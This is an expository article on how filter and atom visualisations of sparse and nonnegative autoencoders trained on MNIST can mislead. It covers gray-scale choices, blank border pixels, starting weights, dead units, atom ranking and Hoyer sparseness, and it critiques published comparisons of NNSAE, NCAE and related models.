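Only the fixed scale draws a weight of zero as mid-gray. The scikit-learn rule would too if the smallest and largest weights were equally far from zero, but it draws every weight above 0.5 in this network as the same white.

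These differences matter most when comparing a nonnegative model with an ordinary one. Under per-filter scaling, a filter whose weights run from 0 to 0.8 appears as white strokes on black, like an MNIST digit, while one whose weights run from −0.8 to 0.8 has a mid-gray background. The nonnegative filter will probably look more like handwriting, but part of that resemblance comes from the plotting code. The MATLAB function can instead make a nonnegative network appear to have many negative weights, because the network's mean weight is positive and subtracting it makes the zeros darker than mid-gray.

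Per-filter scaling also hides how large a filter's weights are. If a unit's weights are random values between −0.001 and 0.001, they get the same full contrast as weights a thousand times larger. If a unit in a nonnegative network has only zero weights, both the course's function and the MATLAB function draw a solid black tile. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues' grid for the NNSAE has such tiles. A fixed scale would make them mid-gray, like any other zeros.

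Using one scale for all the filters in a model doesn't settle how to compare models. In *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, Oursland (2026) trained two networks with 64 hidden units on MNIST: a standard SAE and a network with no decoder whose units compete to account for each digit. Oursland drew the encoding filters with positive weights in blue, negative weights in red and zero in white, and scaled each model to its own largest absolute weight. The competing units' filters looked like whole digits surrounded by weights of the opposite sign. Most of the SAE's filters looked like low-magnitude noise, though a few of these showed a faint trace of a digit.

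With this scaling, "low-magnitude" means small relative to the SAE's largest weight. If just one of the 50,176 weights were ten times the typical size, the rest of the panel would look pale. A histogram of the weights would show whether that happened. Oursland's explanation is that the SAE's structure is in its decoder, but he doesn't draw the decoder's filters.

The absolute size of an encoding filter can also be nearly arbitrary. In a network with untied weights and ReLU units, doubling a unit's encoding weights and bias doubles its activation, and halving its atom then gives the same reconstruction. A penalty on the size of activations favors small encoding weights and large atoms. Many recent SAEs prevent this by fixing the length of every atom. For example, *PhysSAE* (2026) applies an SAE to the hidden layer of a network trained on physics problems and sets $\|d_k\|_2 = 1$ for each atom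 $d_k$, so that all information about scale is in the activations.

Even atoms of equal length can also be misleading on a shared gray scale, because those that cover fewer pixels look brighter. If an atom of length 1 spreads its weight evenly over 100 pixels, each weight is 0.1, but if it covers only 10 pixels, each weight is about 0.32. A short stroke will therefore look about three times as bright as a whole digit even if the network uses both equally, so an atom's brightness doesn't show how strongly it contributes to any reconstruction.

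### Many faint weights can outweigh a few bright ones

Even a well-chosen gray scale can't show every weight that matters. Suppose a unit has a weight of +0.5 on each of 10 pixels that form a short stroke, and −0.06 on each of 100 pixels elsewhere. If a digit has full ink on all 110 pixels, the stroke adds 5 to the weighted sum and the other pixels subtract 6. The net contribution is −1, so a sigmoid unit is less active for this digit than for a blank image, whatever its bias.

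The stroke stands out clearly. On a scale from −1 to 1 with 255 gray steps, its pixels are about 64 steps from mid-gray, while the pixels with negative weights are about 8 steps away and look much like background. Scaling the filter to its own maximum of 0.5 moves the negative pixels to only about 15 steps from mid-gray. Viewers mainly notice the pixels with the largest weights, although the unit's sum includes all of them.

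A histogram helps because the 100 negative weights appear as a tall bar just below zero. It's also easy to compute how much each side contributes on the digits themselves. With $\bar x_i$ for the average value of pixel $i$ over the training images, the two sums

$$\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i\,\bar x_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i:\,w_i<0} w_i\,\bar x_i$$

give the average push up and the average push down. Two numbers per unit, printed under the tile along with the bias, would correct the impression that a filter consists only of its bright stroke. These sums also give no weight to pixels that never have ink, which a plain histogram counts like any others.

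### Border pixels

Some of the weights in a filter image receive no information from the data because their pixels are blank in every image. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports that 65 of MNIST's 784 pixels are zero in all 70,000 images. Each digit fits into a 20×20 box, and 384 pixels would be blank if that box always sat in the exact middle. The number is lower because MNIST centers digits by center of mass, which moves the box off center for lopsided digits and sometimes puts ink in the margin. LeCun and colleagues note that some classifiers do better when the digits are centered by their bounding boxes, and ask anyone who does this to report it. Filters trained on such images should have a much wider border of weights that receive no information. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) finds that far fewer pixels in Fashion-MNIST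 than in MNIST never change or change in only a few images, so the border also depends on the dataset.

What happens to the weights on a blank pixel follows from the gradients. For one image, the gradients of the reconstruction error $E$ with respect to an encoding weight and a decoding weight at pixel $i$ are

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial (W_1)_{ji}} = \delta_j\,x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial (W_2)_{ij}} = \varepsilon_i\,h_j,$$

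where $\delta_j$ is the error signal at hidden unit $j$ and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error signal at output pixel $i$. If $x_i$ is zero in every image, the encoding gradient is always zero. An activity penalty doesn't help, because it enters through $\delta_j$ and gets multiplied by the same zero. The encoding weight keeps its random starting value unless a penalty on the weights themselves moves it.

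Ordinary weight decay does shrink the border weights, though sometimes slowly. With a step size of 0.01 and $\lambda = 0.003$, each step of gradient descent removes 0.003% of the weight, so about 74% of the starting value remains after 10,000 steps. The filters of an SAE trained this way can therefore still have a speckled border, which becomes flat gray if training continues to convergence.

The NCAE's penalty shrinks border weights that start negative toward zero and leaves those that start positive unchanged. If the starting values are symmetric about zero, roughly half of the border pixels in each encoding filter remain as positive specks. In a network with 196 units, the histogram therefore counts more than 6,000 positive weights that are unrelated to handwriting. The same is true of the L1/L2-NCSAE.

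The decoding weights at the same pixels do change during training. The target there is zero, but a sigmoid output is always slightly above zero, so $\varepsilon_i$ is positive for every image and pushes the weights and the offset down, though less strongly as the output approaches zero. A decoding filter without sign constraints can therefore have a dark border while the same unit's encoding filter has a speckled one. If the weights are tied, the decoding error trains the shared weights.

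Many people subtract the dataset's mean gray value, about 0.13, from every pixel before training, which can change all of this. A blank pixel then has the constant value −0.13, so its encoding gradient is $-0.13\,\delta_j$, or −0.13 times the bias gradient. A unit's border weights therefore all move up or down together and act as a second bias, so a flat dark frame around its filter doesn't mean that the unit detects blank margins.

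### The effect of the starting weights

An encoding filter's update is $\delta_j$ times the current digit, so under plain gradient descent the total change over training is a weighted sum of training digits. Any pattern in the random starting weights that is orthogonal to all the digits never changes, and patterns that barely overlap with them change slowly. The weights on border pixels are one example. The final filter is the starting noise plus whatever training added, so if the noise is large enough, the picture looks like noise even though the unit has learned something.

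Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, ran into this with an MNIST autoencoder that had 256 ReLU hidden units, untied weights and ReLU outputs. They wanted to compare an unregularized baseline with two regularized versions, one with dropout, which turns off randomly chosen units during training, and one with their own penalty on covariance between units' activations. The setup came from an earlier dropout study by Nitish Srivastava and colleagues.

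When Cogswell and colleagues drew the starting weights uniformly from the range $\pm\sqrt{3/n}$, the baseline's filters looked like noise, as they had in the earlier study. With starting weights from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.001, the baseline's filters showed faint outlines of digits. If $n$ is the number of inputs to a unit, as is usual, the uniform range is about ±0.062 and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{784}$, or about 0.036. The uniform starting weights were therefore about 36 times as large as the Gaussian ones.

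Cogswell and colleagues printed only the filters from the smaller starting weights, which was the fairer choice because the baseline's filters looked better that way. A reader who saw only the results of the uniform initialization would have compared noisy baseline filters with structured ones, and might have credited the regularizer with all of the difference. They describe how the pictures changed but give reconstruction errors only for the networks whose filters they printed, so it isn't clear how much the networks themselves differed. Starting weights can change what a network learns as well as how noisy its filters look.

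One quick check is to save the starting weights and draw the difference between them and the final weights. If strokes appear in the difference but not in the filter, the noise in the filter was left over from the starting weights. It also helps to use the same starting distribution for every model in a comparison, and the same seed where the architectures allow it.

Accuracy can be averaged over several runs, as Oursland does over five, but a grid of filters comes from a single network. Choosing that network before looking at the filters, for example by taking the first seed, avoids selecting the best-looking grid. Grids from other seeds show whether overall features, such as the share of noisy tiles, are stable. Checking whether individual filters recur requires matching them between runs.

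### Unused units

A noisy tile may belong to a unit that the network never uses, a possibility the scikit-learn example mentions for weights that look unstructured. But the example stops training after eight passes through the data and notes that longer training would make the weights much smoother, so its filters could look rough just because training was short. A noisy tile might also belong to a working unit that started with large weights. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the unit's activations.

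Definitions of an unused or "dead" unit vary. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), which trains k-sparse autoencoders on the activations of a weather-forecasting network, counts a unit as dead if it hasn't been among the top $k$ for the last 5 million input vectors. Oursland counts a unit as dead if the variance of its output is below 0.01. These rules can give different results. Suppose a unit outputs 0.5 for one digit in a hundred and 0 for the rest. Its variance is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.5^2$, or about 0.0025, so it is dead by Oursland's rule, although it is active for about 600 of the 60,000 training digits. A variance threshold also depends on the scale of the activations, which is partly arbitrary in untied networks. But it catches units stuck at a constant positive value, which a rule based on activity would miss.

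For MNIST, it's easy to run all the training digits through the network and count how many activate each unit. Sigmoid units never output exactly zero, so the count needs a stated threshold.

The weather study also found that autoencoders with a smaller $k$ took considerably longer to clear their dead units, especially in large dictionaries. So if networks with different values of $k$ are compared after equal training time, the one with the smallest $k$ may have the largest number of noisy tiles simply because more of its units haven't been used yet.

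Reporting the number of dead units is now fairly standard for SAEs trained on larger networks. *CADENCE* (2026), which applies an SAE to a model of heart recordings, lists it alongside reconstruction quality and the average number of active units. It also reduces the number of dead units with an auxiliary loss, an added term that trains the least-used units to reconstruct what the others miss. Grids of digit filters should come with the same count, and the dead units should stay in the grid, because leaving them out makes a network that uses 60 of its 196 units look as rich as one that uses all of them.

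### Which units to show, and in what order

A grid of 196 filters fits on a page. Larger dictionaries usually don't, so someone has to choose which filters to show. The scikit-learn example draws the first 16 of 40 units, which is fine because the order of units in a trained network is normally arbitrary. A random sample works the same way, but a small one can leave out whole kinds of filter. If 10% of a large dictionary's units are noise, a random sample of 25 has about a 7% chance of containing none of them. If 5% are noise, the chance is about 28%.

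Sorting the units first is riskier, as Costa and colleagues' comparison of five SAE designs on MNIST makes clear. Each of their dictionaries has 1,000 atoms of length 1, and the target is 10 active units per digit. Four of the designs share the same form,

$$z = \sigma\big(W^\top(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b\big), \qquad \hat x = Dz + b_{\text{pre}},$$

where the columns of $D$ are the atoms, $W$ holds separate encoding weights, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is an offset image that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. They differ in $\sigma$, the function that makes the code sparse. The ReLU model relies on a penalty to keep activations few. JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero. TopK applies the k-sparse autoencoder's rule to each image, and BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ values per image across a batch, so that some digits can use more units than others.

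The fifth design, MP-SAE, follows an older algorithm, matching pursuit, and chooses atoms one at a time. It starts with the residual $r = x - b_{\text{pre}}$, picks the atom with the largest inner product $d_j^\top r$, uses that product as the atom's activation, and subtracts the scaled atom from the residual. It then repeats these steps on the new residual. It needs no separate encoding weights, so it has about half as many parameters as the other designs. It still reconstructed the digits better than they did at every sparsity level tested with 1,000 atoms. At $k = 10$ it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others leveled off.

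Costa and colleagues drew pictures of 25 atoms from each dictionary, or 2.5% of it, using two different rankings. When they ranked the atoms by how many digits activated them, ReLU's atoms looked like whole digits and the other designs' looked like pen strokes, with MP-SAE's strokes the most precise. When they ranked the atoms by mean activation instead, the pictures for the four shallow designs hardly changed, but MP-SAE's showed clean, idealized digits rather than strokes.

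MP-SAE chooses its first atom to match the whole digit, so that atom gets a large activation. By the tenth, most of the digit has been reconstructed and only small corrections remain. Suppose a digit-like atom is active on 0.8% of images with an average activation of 6 when active, and a stroke is active on 1.2% with an average of 1.5. The stroke ranks higher by frequency, but the digit-like atom has the higher mean activation over all images, 0.048 against 0.018. Costa and colleagues confirm that atoms with high mean activations tend to be chosen early and used slightly less often.

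MP-SAE seems to start from something like a template of a whole digit and refine it with strokes, so showing only one of the two rankings would be misleading, even though both are accurate. The frequency ranking alone could suggest that the model decomposes digits into strokes, and the other ranking alone that it stores templates of whole digits. Costa and colleagues illustrate the process on one image, a zero with an extra stroke inside it. MP-SAE had the overall shape after two atoms, while JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK assembled both the zero and the inner stroke from several strokes. The ReLU model never recovered the inner stroke.

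The usefulness of a frequency ranking also depends on how evenly a network uses its atoms. With ten of 1,000 atoms active per digit, the average atom is active on 1% of digits. In the ReLU and MP-SAE dictionaries, all atoms are active about equally often, so the top 25 are used barely more than the rest. In the JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries, some atoms are active very often and others rarely, so the top 25 account for a larger share of the reconstructions but may be unlike most of the dictionary.

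Near-identical filters can also crowd a small grid. Costa and colleagues measured the largest total overlap between one atom and any $r$ others. MP-SAE had the most overlap across its whole dictionary but the least among the atoms it used for any one digit, because subtracting an atom from the residual makes similar atoms unlikely to be chosen next. Among the shallow designs, ReLU had the most overlap and TopK the least. Twenty-five similar tiles could therefore mean that the code is redundant or that only the dictionary is, and drawing the atoms used for each digit would show which.

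All four shallow dictionaries contained an unusual atom that closely resembled $-b_{\text{pre}}$, the negative of the offset image. In the ReLU and JumpReLU models, it was the atom active most often. When it is active, it cancels some of the offset. Its tile would be puzzling on its own, but its role is obvious next to a picture of the offset, which is a good reason to draw the offset along with the filters. A random sample of 25 atoms would have included this one only one time in forty.

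### Strokes and global features at the same sparsity

The TopK result seems to contradict the k-sparse experiment, in which Makhzani and Frey found the filters at $k = 10$ too global to divide a digit into parts. Costa and colleagues describe the TopK filters as pen strokes, although both networks were trained on MNIST, have 1,000 hidden units and keep the 10 largest activations. But the two setups differ in several ways.

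| | Makhzani and Frey | Costa and colleagues, TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding weights | Tied to the atoms | Separate from the atoms |
| Length of each atom | Free | Fixed at 1 |
| Offset image | Added to the output | Subtracted from the input, added to the output |
| Keeping units in use | $k$ starts high and falls during training | Auxiliary loss |
| Atoms shown | No ranking stated | Top 25 by frequency and by mean activation |

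Training may differ too. Makhzani and Frey used stochastic gradient descent with momentum for 5,000 passes through the data, starting from Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 0.01. Costa and colleagues give a training schedule only for their experiments on large vision models, where they used 50 passes and a different optimizer.

Neither paper tests which of these differences matters. The network with global filters was the one trained by lowering $k$ gradually from 100, although that schedule might have been expected to favor strokes, since the units first learn small features and then have to adapt. Tied weights might matter more, because each filter is then used both to choose which units are active and to draw part of the reconstruction.

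The choice of atoms could also explain much of the disagreement. In the TopK dictionary, atoms differ widely in how often they are active, and the frequently used ones also have slightly higher activations, so both of Costa and colleagues' rankings favor frequently used atoms. Those atoms would plausibly be strokes, because a stroke can be useful for several digit classes while a more global shape suits only one. The other 975 atoms might look more like what Makhzani and Frey saw. A random sample from the TopK dictionary would test this without any new training. Some of the disagreement may also be in the wording, since two people could describe the same filter as a long pen stroke and as a global feature.

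### A dictionary prepared for display

Some choices made during training also affect the picture. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) propose explaining a classifier's decision by rewriting its input as a sum of atoms and measuring how much each atom contributed. They illustrate learned atoms with part of an 800-atom dictionary trained on MNIST, which they describe as an expressive variety of localized stroke contours.

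The atoms come from a tied autoencoder, which computes $z = D^\top x$ plus random noise, then $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z - \tanh z)$, and reconstructs the digit as $Dh$. The middle step suppresses weak responses. For example, a $z$ of 0.5 becomes 0.04, while a $z$ of 3 becomes 2.0. A penalty on average activations increases sparsity further.

For the dictionary in the figure, Schnake and colleagues added three steps, listed in their supplementary notes. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the input pixels, which ran from 0 to 2, and trained the network to reconstruct the clean digit. They randomly shifted each batch of digits twice, by up to 3 pixels in each direction. They stored a running average of the weights instead of the final weights. With their decay of 0.99, this average covers roughly the last hundred training steps.

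Each of these steps should make the atoms look better. Pixel noise favors smooth atoms, much as weight decay does, because the noise partly averages out when an atom spreads its weight over neighboring pixels. Shifting the digits by up to 6 pixels in total leaves far fewer border pixels blank. It also makes whole-digit atoms less useful, because 800 atoms can't cover every digit in every position, while a short stroke is useful in any position. Averaging the weights removes some of the speckle left by individual training steps. Schnake and colleagues don't show the atoms with and without these steps, so the size of each effect is unknown.

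According to its caption, the figure also shows only a subset of atoms of intermediate length, which leaves out the shortest and the longest. Since these atoms have no fixed length, the shortest may well include units that the network barely used.

Schnake and colleagues used none of the three steps to make the dictionaries for their MNIST experiment. These dictionaries had 400 atoms and were trained for longer, with a weaker sparsity penalty. The researchers added a watermark to every training image of a 6, so that a classifier could learn to recognize the mark instead of the digit. They then removed the atoms that overlapped most with the watermark's known location and retrained the classifier on the cleaned images. For three kinds of watermark, its accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of the accuracy of a classifier retrained on images without watermarks. The experiment is good evidence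 that their atoms can separate a watermark from a digit, but the strokes in the figure come from a different dictionary, trained in a way that favors strokes.

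## Judging published comparisons of nonnegative autoencoders

In their developers' published tests, nonnegative autoencoders often reconstructed digits more accurately than an ordinary SAE, and classifiers that used their activations often started from a higher accuracy. The developers tend to credit these gains to the strokes they see in the filters, but their results give little support for that explanation. Some models with similar filters got very different scores, and one model's lead over another shrank or reversed between papers.

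### Similar filters, different test errors

Lemme and colleagues compared the NNSAE with plain NMF and with NMFSC, a version of NMF from Hoyer's *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* (2004) that lets the user fix how sparse the basis images and the codes should be. They gave each method 100 hidden units or basis images, trained on 10,000 digits, kept 2,000 for validation, tested on 50,000 and averaged their results over ten runs. They printed a few filters from NMFSC and the NNSAE, described both sets as covering only "blob-like areas", and concluded that the NNSAE generates similar filters to the NMF methods.

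The errors below are mean squared errors per pixel, and sparseness is the average Hoyer score.

| Method | Training error | Validation error | Test error | Filter sparseness | Code sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 0.011 | 0.222 | 0.047 | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| NMFSC | 0.014 | 0.108 | 0.109 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| NNSAE | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.93 | 0.35 |

On the test digits, NMFSC's error was seven times the NNSAE's, even though their filters look similar. The filters probably didn't cause this difference. The training errors are nearly equal, so all three sets of filters can build digits about equally well. The difference appears only when the methods have to encode new digits. The NNSAE does this in one pass, while the two NMF methods have to search for new codes.

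The search for the best code seems to have failed. The average squared pixel value in MNIST is about 0.11, so reconstructing every digit as a blank image would give an error of about 0.11. NMFSC did no better, and plain NMF's validation error was twice as high. Plain NMF can always produce a blank image with a code of all zeros, so a search that found the best code could never do worse than about 0.11.

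The scale of the activations may be part of the problem. Hoyer's algorithm fixes the length of each row of $H$, which contains one basis image's activations for every digit in the set. The validation set is a fifth the size of the training set, and the test set is five times the size of the training set. If the implementation of plain NMF also fixed the row lengths for new digits, the activations would be about $\sqrt5$ times too large on the validation set and $\sqrt5$ times too small on the test set. The errors would then be very roughly 0.17 and 0.04, not far from the reported 0.222 and 0.047. This is only a guess, and it doesn't explain NMFSC's errors, which are about the same on both sets. In any case, the test errors shouldn't count as evidence about the filters.

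A second experiment by Lemme and colleagues is more informative because it varies only the decay on negative weights. Decay raised the filters' sparseness from 0.53 to about 0.94, but it also increased the test reconstruction error by almost 40%, from 0.0107 without decay to 0.0149 at a decay rate of 0.1. Lemme and colleagues conclude that some negative weights seem to help reconstruction. They also suggest that the nonnegativity constraint itself makes the filters of all three methods about equally sparse.

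### What Hoyer's score can't detect

The sparseness scores in this literature mostly come from Hoyer's formula. For a filter $w$ with $n$ weights, it is

$$s(w) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|w\|_1/\|w\|_2}{\sqrt{n}-1},$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and $\|w\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If $k$ of the weights have the same nonzero size and the rest are zero, the ratio is $\sqrt{k}$. For a 28×28 filter, $\sqrt{n}$ is 28, so the score becomes

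$$s = \frac{28-\sqrt{k}}{27}.$$

| Nonzero pixels of equal size | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.87 |
| 150 (about as many as a whole digit) | 0.58 |
| 784 | 0 |

The formula contains only sums over all the weights, so the position of each weight makes no difference. Twenty equal pixels score 0.87 whether they form a stroke or are scattered over the image. The score therefore can't support a claim that a filter is localized or looks like a stroke.

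A measure of distance can distinguish a stroke from scattered pixels. For example, one can compute the root-mean-square distance of the weights from their center. For 20 equally weighted pixels, this is about 2.9 pixels if they form a bar 2 pixels wide and 10 long, and about 8 if they are scattered at random over a 20×20 box. Counting the connected pieces in each filter would also help, since a scattered set has many and a stroke has one.

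The score also ignores the sign of each weight, and it depends on the image size. Cropping the images to 20×20 before training would lower the score of the same 20-pixel stroke from 0.87 to 0.82, only because there would be less blank border.

A higher score isn't always better, either. A filter with 8 equal nonzero pixels would score 0.93, the NNSAE's average. Real weights are unequal, so the NNSAE's filters probably use more than 8 pixels, but they are still closer to dots than to strokes. A researcher who wants strokes should look for a middling-to-high score rather than the highest one.

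Hoyer's formula is still a reasonable way to measure sparseness despite these limits. According to *DeepHoyer* (2019), it meets five of the six criteria in a well-known survey of sparsity measures, more than any other common measure. Multiplying all of a filter's weights by a constant also doesn't change the score, which matters because the scale of a filter can be arbitrary. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses the formula for that reason, while noting that it arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity. The score is undefined for a filter whose weights are all zero, so a paper with such filters, like the next one, should say how it counted them.

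### Better reconstruction with the NCAE

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues trained the SAE, NNSAE, NCAE and NMF on the full MNIST training set, with 196 units or basis images each. They report the reconstruction error as half the total squared error per digit. Dividing by 392 gives the squared error per pixel, which is easier to compare with the 2010 results.

| Method | Printed error | Error per pixel |
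|---|---|---|
| SAE | 7.50 | 0.019 |
| NNSAE | 4.38 | 0.011 |
| NMF | 2.81 | 0.007 |
| NCAE | 1.88 | 0.005 |

The NNSAE's error is in line with what Lemme and colleagues found, given that it has nearly twice as many units here. NMF did better than the NNSAE here, which is further evidence that something went wrong with NMF's encoding in 2010. The NCAE had the lowest error, and its reconstructed digits also look the sharpest. Its error was lower than the SAE's and the NNSAE's at every hidden-layer size tested, and close to NMF's. Its encoding and decoding filters were also sparser than the SAE's by Hoyer's score, and its average activations were closer to the target of 0.05.

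The NCAE's better reconstruction could come from its looser weight penalty, though Hosseini-Asl and colleagues take these results as evidence that the nonnegativity constraint forces the network to learn strokes and dots, which then improve the reconstruction. The NCAE penalizes negative weights just as the SAE does but exempts positive ones, so it is arguably less constrained. For any given set of weights, its total loss is therefore equal to the SAE's or lower. A network that can use large positive weights without penalty should usually reconstruct better, whether or not its filters look like strokes.

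Lemme and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion. They used no decay on positive weights in either condition, so the only difference was the penalty on negative weights, which made reconstruction worse. The natural control for the NCAE would be an SAE with a much weaker decay on all its weights. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues say they tried a range of penalty values for each method, but they report errors only for the values they chose.

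The visual comparison is harder to assess because the text contradicts itself. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues first write that the NCAE's filters are "more sparse and localized than SAE, NNSAE, and NMF". A few sentences later, they write that the features of the NNSAE and NMF "are more local than NCAE" and therefore harder to recognize as strokes, dots or parts of digits. Perhaps they mean that the best filters are neither too large nor too small. That is reasonable, but then more localized filters aren't always better, and a reader would need to know what size they consider right.

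The criterion seems even less settled in their experiment with photographs of faces. They judge most of the NNSAE and NMF features to be holistic (covering whole faces), and explain that the hard constraint on negative weights forces these methods to learn complex filters. So they find the same two methods too local on digits and too holistic on faces, and prefer the NCAE both times. Both judgments could be right, since faces and digits are quite different, but when nobody states a criterion in advance, it's easy to find a reason to prefer the new method's filters.

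*Constrained Autoencoders for Data Representation and Dictionary Learning*, a later overview by Ayinde and Zurada, describes the filters of both models as localized structures such as strokes and dots. It shows 32 randomly selected filters each from an NNSAE and an NCAE, both with 196 units and trained on all 60,000 training digits. The earlier paper, which Zurada also co-wrote, said the NNSAE's filters were hard to recognize as strokes and dots. The networks and the sample of filters may differ between the papers, but the disagreement suggests that these labels aren't reliable enough to rank two nonnegative models.

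The overview also contains a more useful picture, which connects the filters to a reconstruction. Ayinde and Zurada pass an image of a 6 through an NCAE with a linear output and show it as the sum of four decoding filters, scaled by activations of 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. However, they print activations to one decimal place, so a unit shown as 0.0 could have an activation of almost 0.05. The four large activations add up to 2.4, while 192 units at 0.04 would add up to 7.7. Printing the reconstruction from the four filters alone next to the full one would show whether the remaining units matter.

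### One run, and one digit followed through the network

Ayinde and Zurada compared their L1/L2-NCSAE with the NCAE, the SAE and a dropout autoencoder, again with 196 hidden units. They write that these experiments "were run one time and recorded", so their conclusion that the L1/L2-NCSAE's filters are the sparsest and most localized rests on one network per method. That is probably enough to distinguish it from the SAE, whose filters look very different. But the L1/L2-NCSAE and the NCAE differ only by an extra penalty on negative weights, so a reader would want to see whether their filters differ more than those of two NCAEs trained with different seeds.

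On the training digits, the new model, the L1/L2-NCSAE, had a lower reconstruction error than the others on average, but it did worse than the NCAE once the hidden layer had more than 400 units. Ayinde and Zurada take the low errors of both nonnegative models as a sign that the constraint helps the network learn the parts essential for reconstructing digits. If so, the model with the sparser and more localized filters should keep its lead in larger networks, but it doesn't. A simpler explanation would be that the extra penalty raises the error somewhat when there are plenty of units.

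Ayinde and Zurada also trace their image of a 2 through every layer of the small network they trained on three digits, which is a better idea than stopping at the filters. The network has layers of 784, 10, 10 and 3 units. In the second hidden layer, the second, sixth, eighth and tenth units are the most active, with activations of 0.091, 0.069, 0.061 and 0.061. The output layer assigns the digit 2 a probability of 99.62%. At each step, Ayinde and Zurada attribute the result to the strong connections between the most active units.

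The four second-layer activations are small for a prediction with 99.62% probability. They add up to only 0.28, and training pushes every unit toward an average activation of 0.05, so these units are not far above their usual level. The output layer computes each class's probability from a weighted sum, and 99.62% requires the sum for 2 to exceed the others by at least 5.6. If the four units alone were responsible, their weights to the correct class would have to be about 20 higher, on average, than their weights to the others. The biases and the other six units probably also contribute. This could be checked with a table of each unit's contribution to the final sum (activation times weight, with the bias listed separately), but not with a drawing whose weights are scaled to the range from −1 to 1.

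The network is also much easier to follow than the ones in the filter comparison. Ayinde and Zurada kept it small because they thought the larger layers needed for all ten digits might limit interpretability. Being able to follow a digit through ten units is therefore weak evidence that anyone could follow one through 196 units.

### Classification accuracy in the two papers

Both papers also test whether the features help a classifier. The researchers first train an autoencoder on the digits, with 200 units in Hosseini-Asl and colleagues' networks and 196 in Ayinde and Zurada's. They train a second autoencoder, with 20 units, on the activations of the first. They then add a softmax layer, which turns weighted sums into class probabilities, and train only that layer with digit labels. This gives the accuracy before fine-tuning. Finally, they fine-tune by training the whole network further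 with the labels. All the results below are percentages averaged over ten runs.

| First and second layers trained as | Before, Hosseini-Asl and colleagues | Before, Ayinde and Zurada | After, Hosseini-Asl and colleagues | After, Ayinde and Zurada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 52.8 | 73.5 | 97.29 | 97.7 |
| NNSAE | 69.7 | 70.2 | 97.18 | 97.0 |
| NCAE | 84.8 | 84.4 | 97.91 | 97.4 |
| L1/L2-NCSAE | – | 84.7 | – | 97.4 |
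| Denoising autoencoder | 11.3 | 55.1 | 97.11 | 97.2 |
| Denoising autoencoder with the NCAE's penalty | 84.4 | – | 97.42 | – |
| Dropout autoencoder | 16.8 | 17.2 | 96.73 | 96.4 |

The NCAE's lead before fine-tuning appears in both papers and is far too large to be due to chance. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues' NCAE also needed less fine-tuning, finishing in 97 iterations while the SAE used all 400 that they allowed. Someone who wanted features that work well with a simple classifier, or a network that needs little further training, would have had a good reason to choose the NCAE.

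After fine-tuning, the differences nearly disappear and the order changes. The NCAE leads the SAE by 0.62 percentage points in the earlier paper, or about 62 of the 10,000 test digits, and trails it by 0.3 points in the later one. Both differences are larger than expected from the variation between runs. The SAE has the highest fine-tuned accuracy in Ayinde and Zurada's table, but their discussion of these results compares the L1/L2-NCSAE with every other model except the SAE. They acknowledge in their abstract that the nonnegative network loses a little accuracy.

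Before fine-tuning, the accuracies of the NCAE, NNSAE and dropout autoencoder each differ by no more than about half a point between the two papers. From the earlier paper to the later one, the SAE gained 21 points and the denoising autoencoder, which learns to rebuild clean digits from corrupted ones, gained 44. The denoising autoencoder's 11.3% in the earlier paper is the accuracy of labeling every digit "1", yet the same network reached 97.11% after fine-tuning. Its features therefore can't have been useless, and something about how the researchers trained the second layer or the classifier must have kept the classifier from using them. The size of the NCAE's lead before fine-tuning depends heavily on how well the competing methods were set up.

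Four more units in the first layer can hardly explain a 21-point change. Ayinde and Zurada chose their penalties using 9,000 held-out images and then retrained on all the data, whereas Hosseini-Asl and colleagues describe choosing theirs by trial and error. If Ayinde and Zurada also trained the SAE without the factor of ½ in the reconstruction error and kept the same decay, the decay was half as strong relative to the error. This would fit the idea that decay on positive weights was limiting the SAE, but neither paper tests it.

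Some of Ayinde and Zurada's statistics also need care. They print a standard deviation of 0.0087 for the L1/L2-NCSAE after fine-tuning. With that value and ten runs per model, an ordinary test would find no significant difference from the SAE, but they report a p-value below 0.001. That p-value would fit a standard deviation of 0.00087, so the printed value is probably a typo. They also report that the L1/L2-NCSAE beat the NCAE before fine-tuning, with a p-value of 0.0018. The difference is 0.3 points and both standard deviations are about 0.8 points, which would normally give a p-value of about 0.4. A test that pairs runs by seed could give a lower value, but they don't mention one. It would be safer to treat these two models as tied both before and after fine-tuning.

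### From the picture to the cause

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues report that the NCAE classifies better than the other networks, and they attribute this partly to its filters. They print each network's first-layer filters after fine-tuning, observe that the NCAE's show distinct parts while the others' are more holistic, and conclude that this property leads to better discrimination between classes in later layers. But the experiment doesn't vary the filters' appearance while holding everything else fixed, so it doesn't show that the difference in filters causes the better classification.

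The best evidence for nonnegative autoencoders comes from the denoising autoencoder. Adding the NCAE's penalty raised its accuracy from 11.3% to 84.4% before fine-tuning and from 97.11% to 97.42% after it. The change of penalty therefore helps in two kinds of autoencoder, so the result is unlikely to be peculiar to one baseline. This shows that the change improves the classifier, but the filters are only one of several things it affects. It also removes the decay on positive weights, which probably lets activations vary more from digit to digit and makes them easier for a softmax layer to use. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues also penalize negative weights in the NCAE's softmax layer, so the classifiers may differ too.

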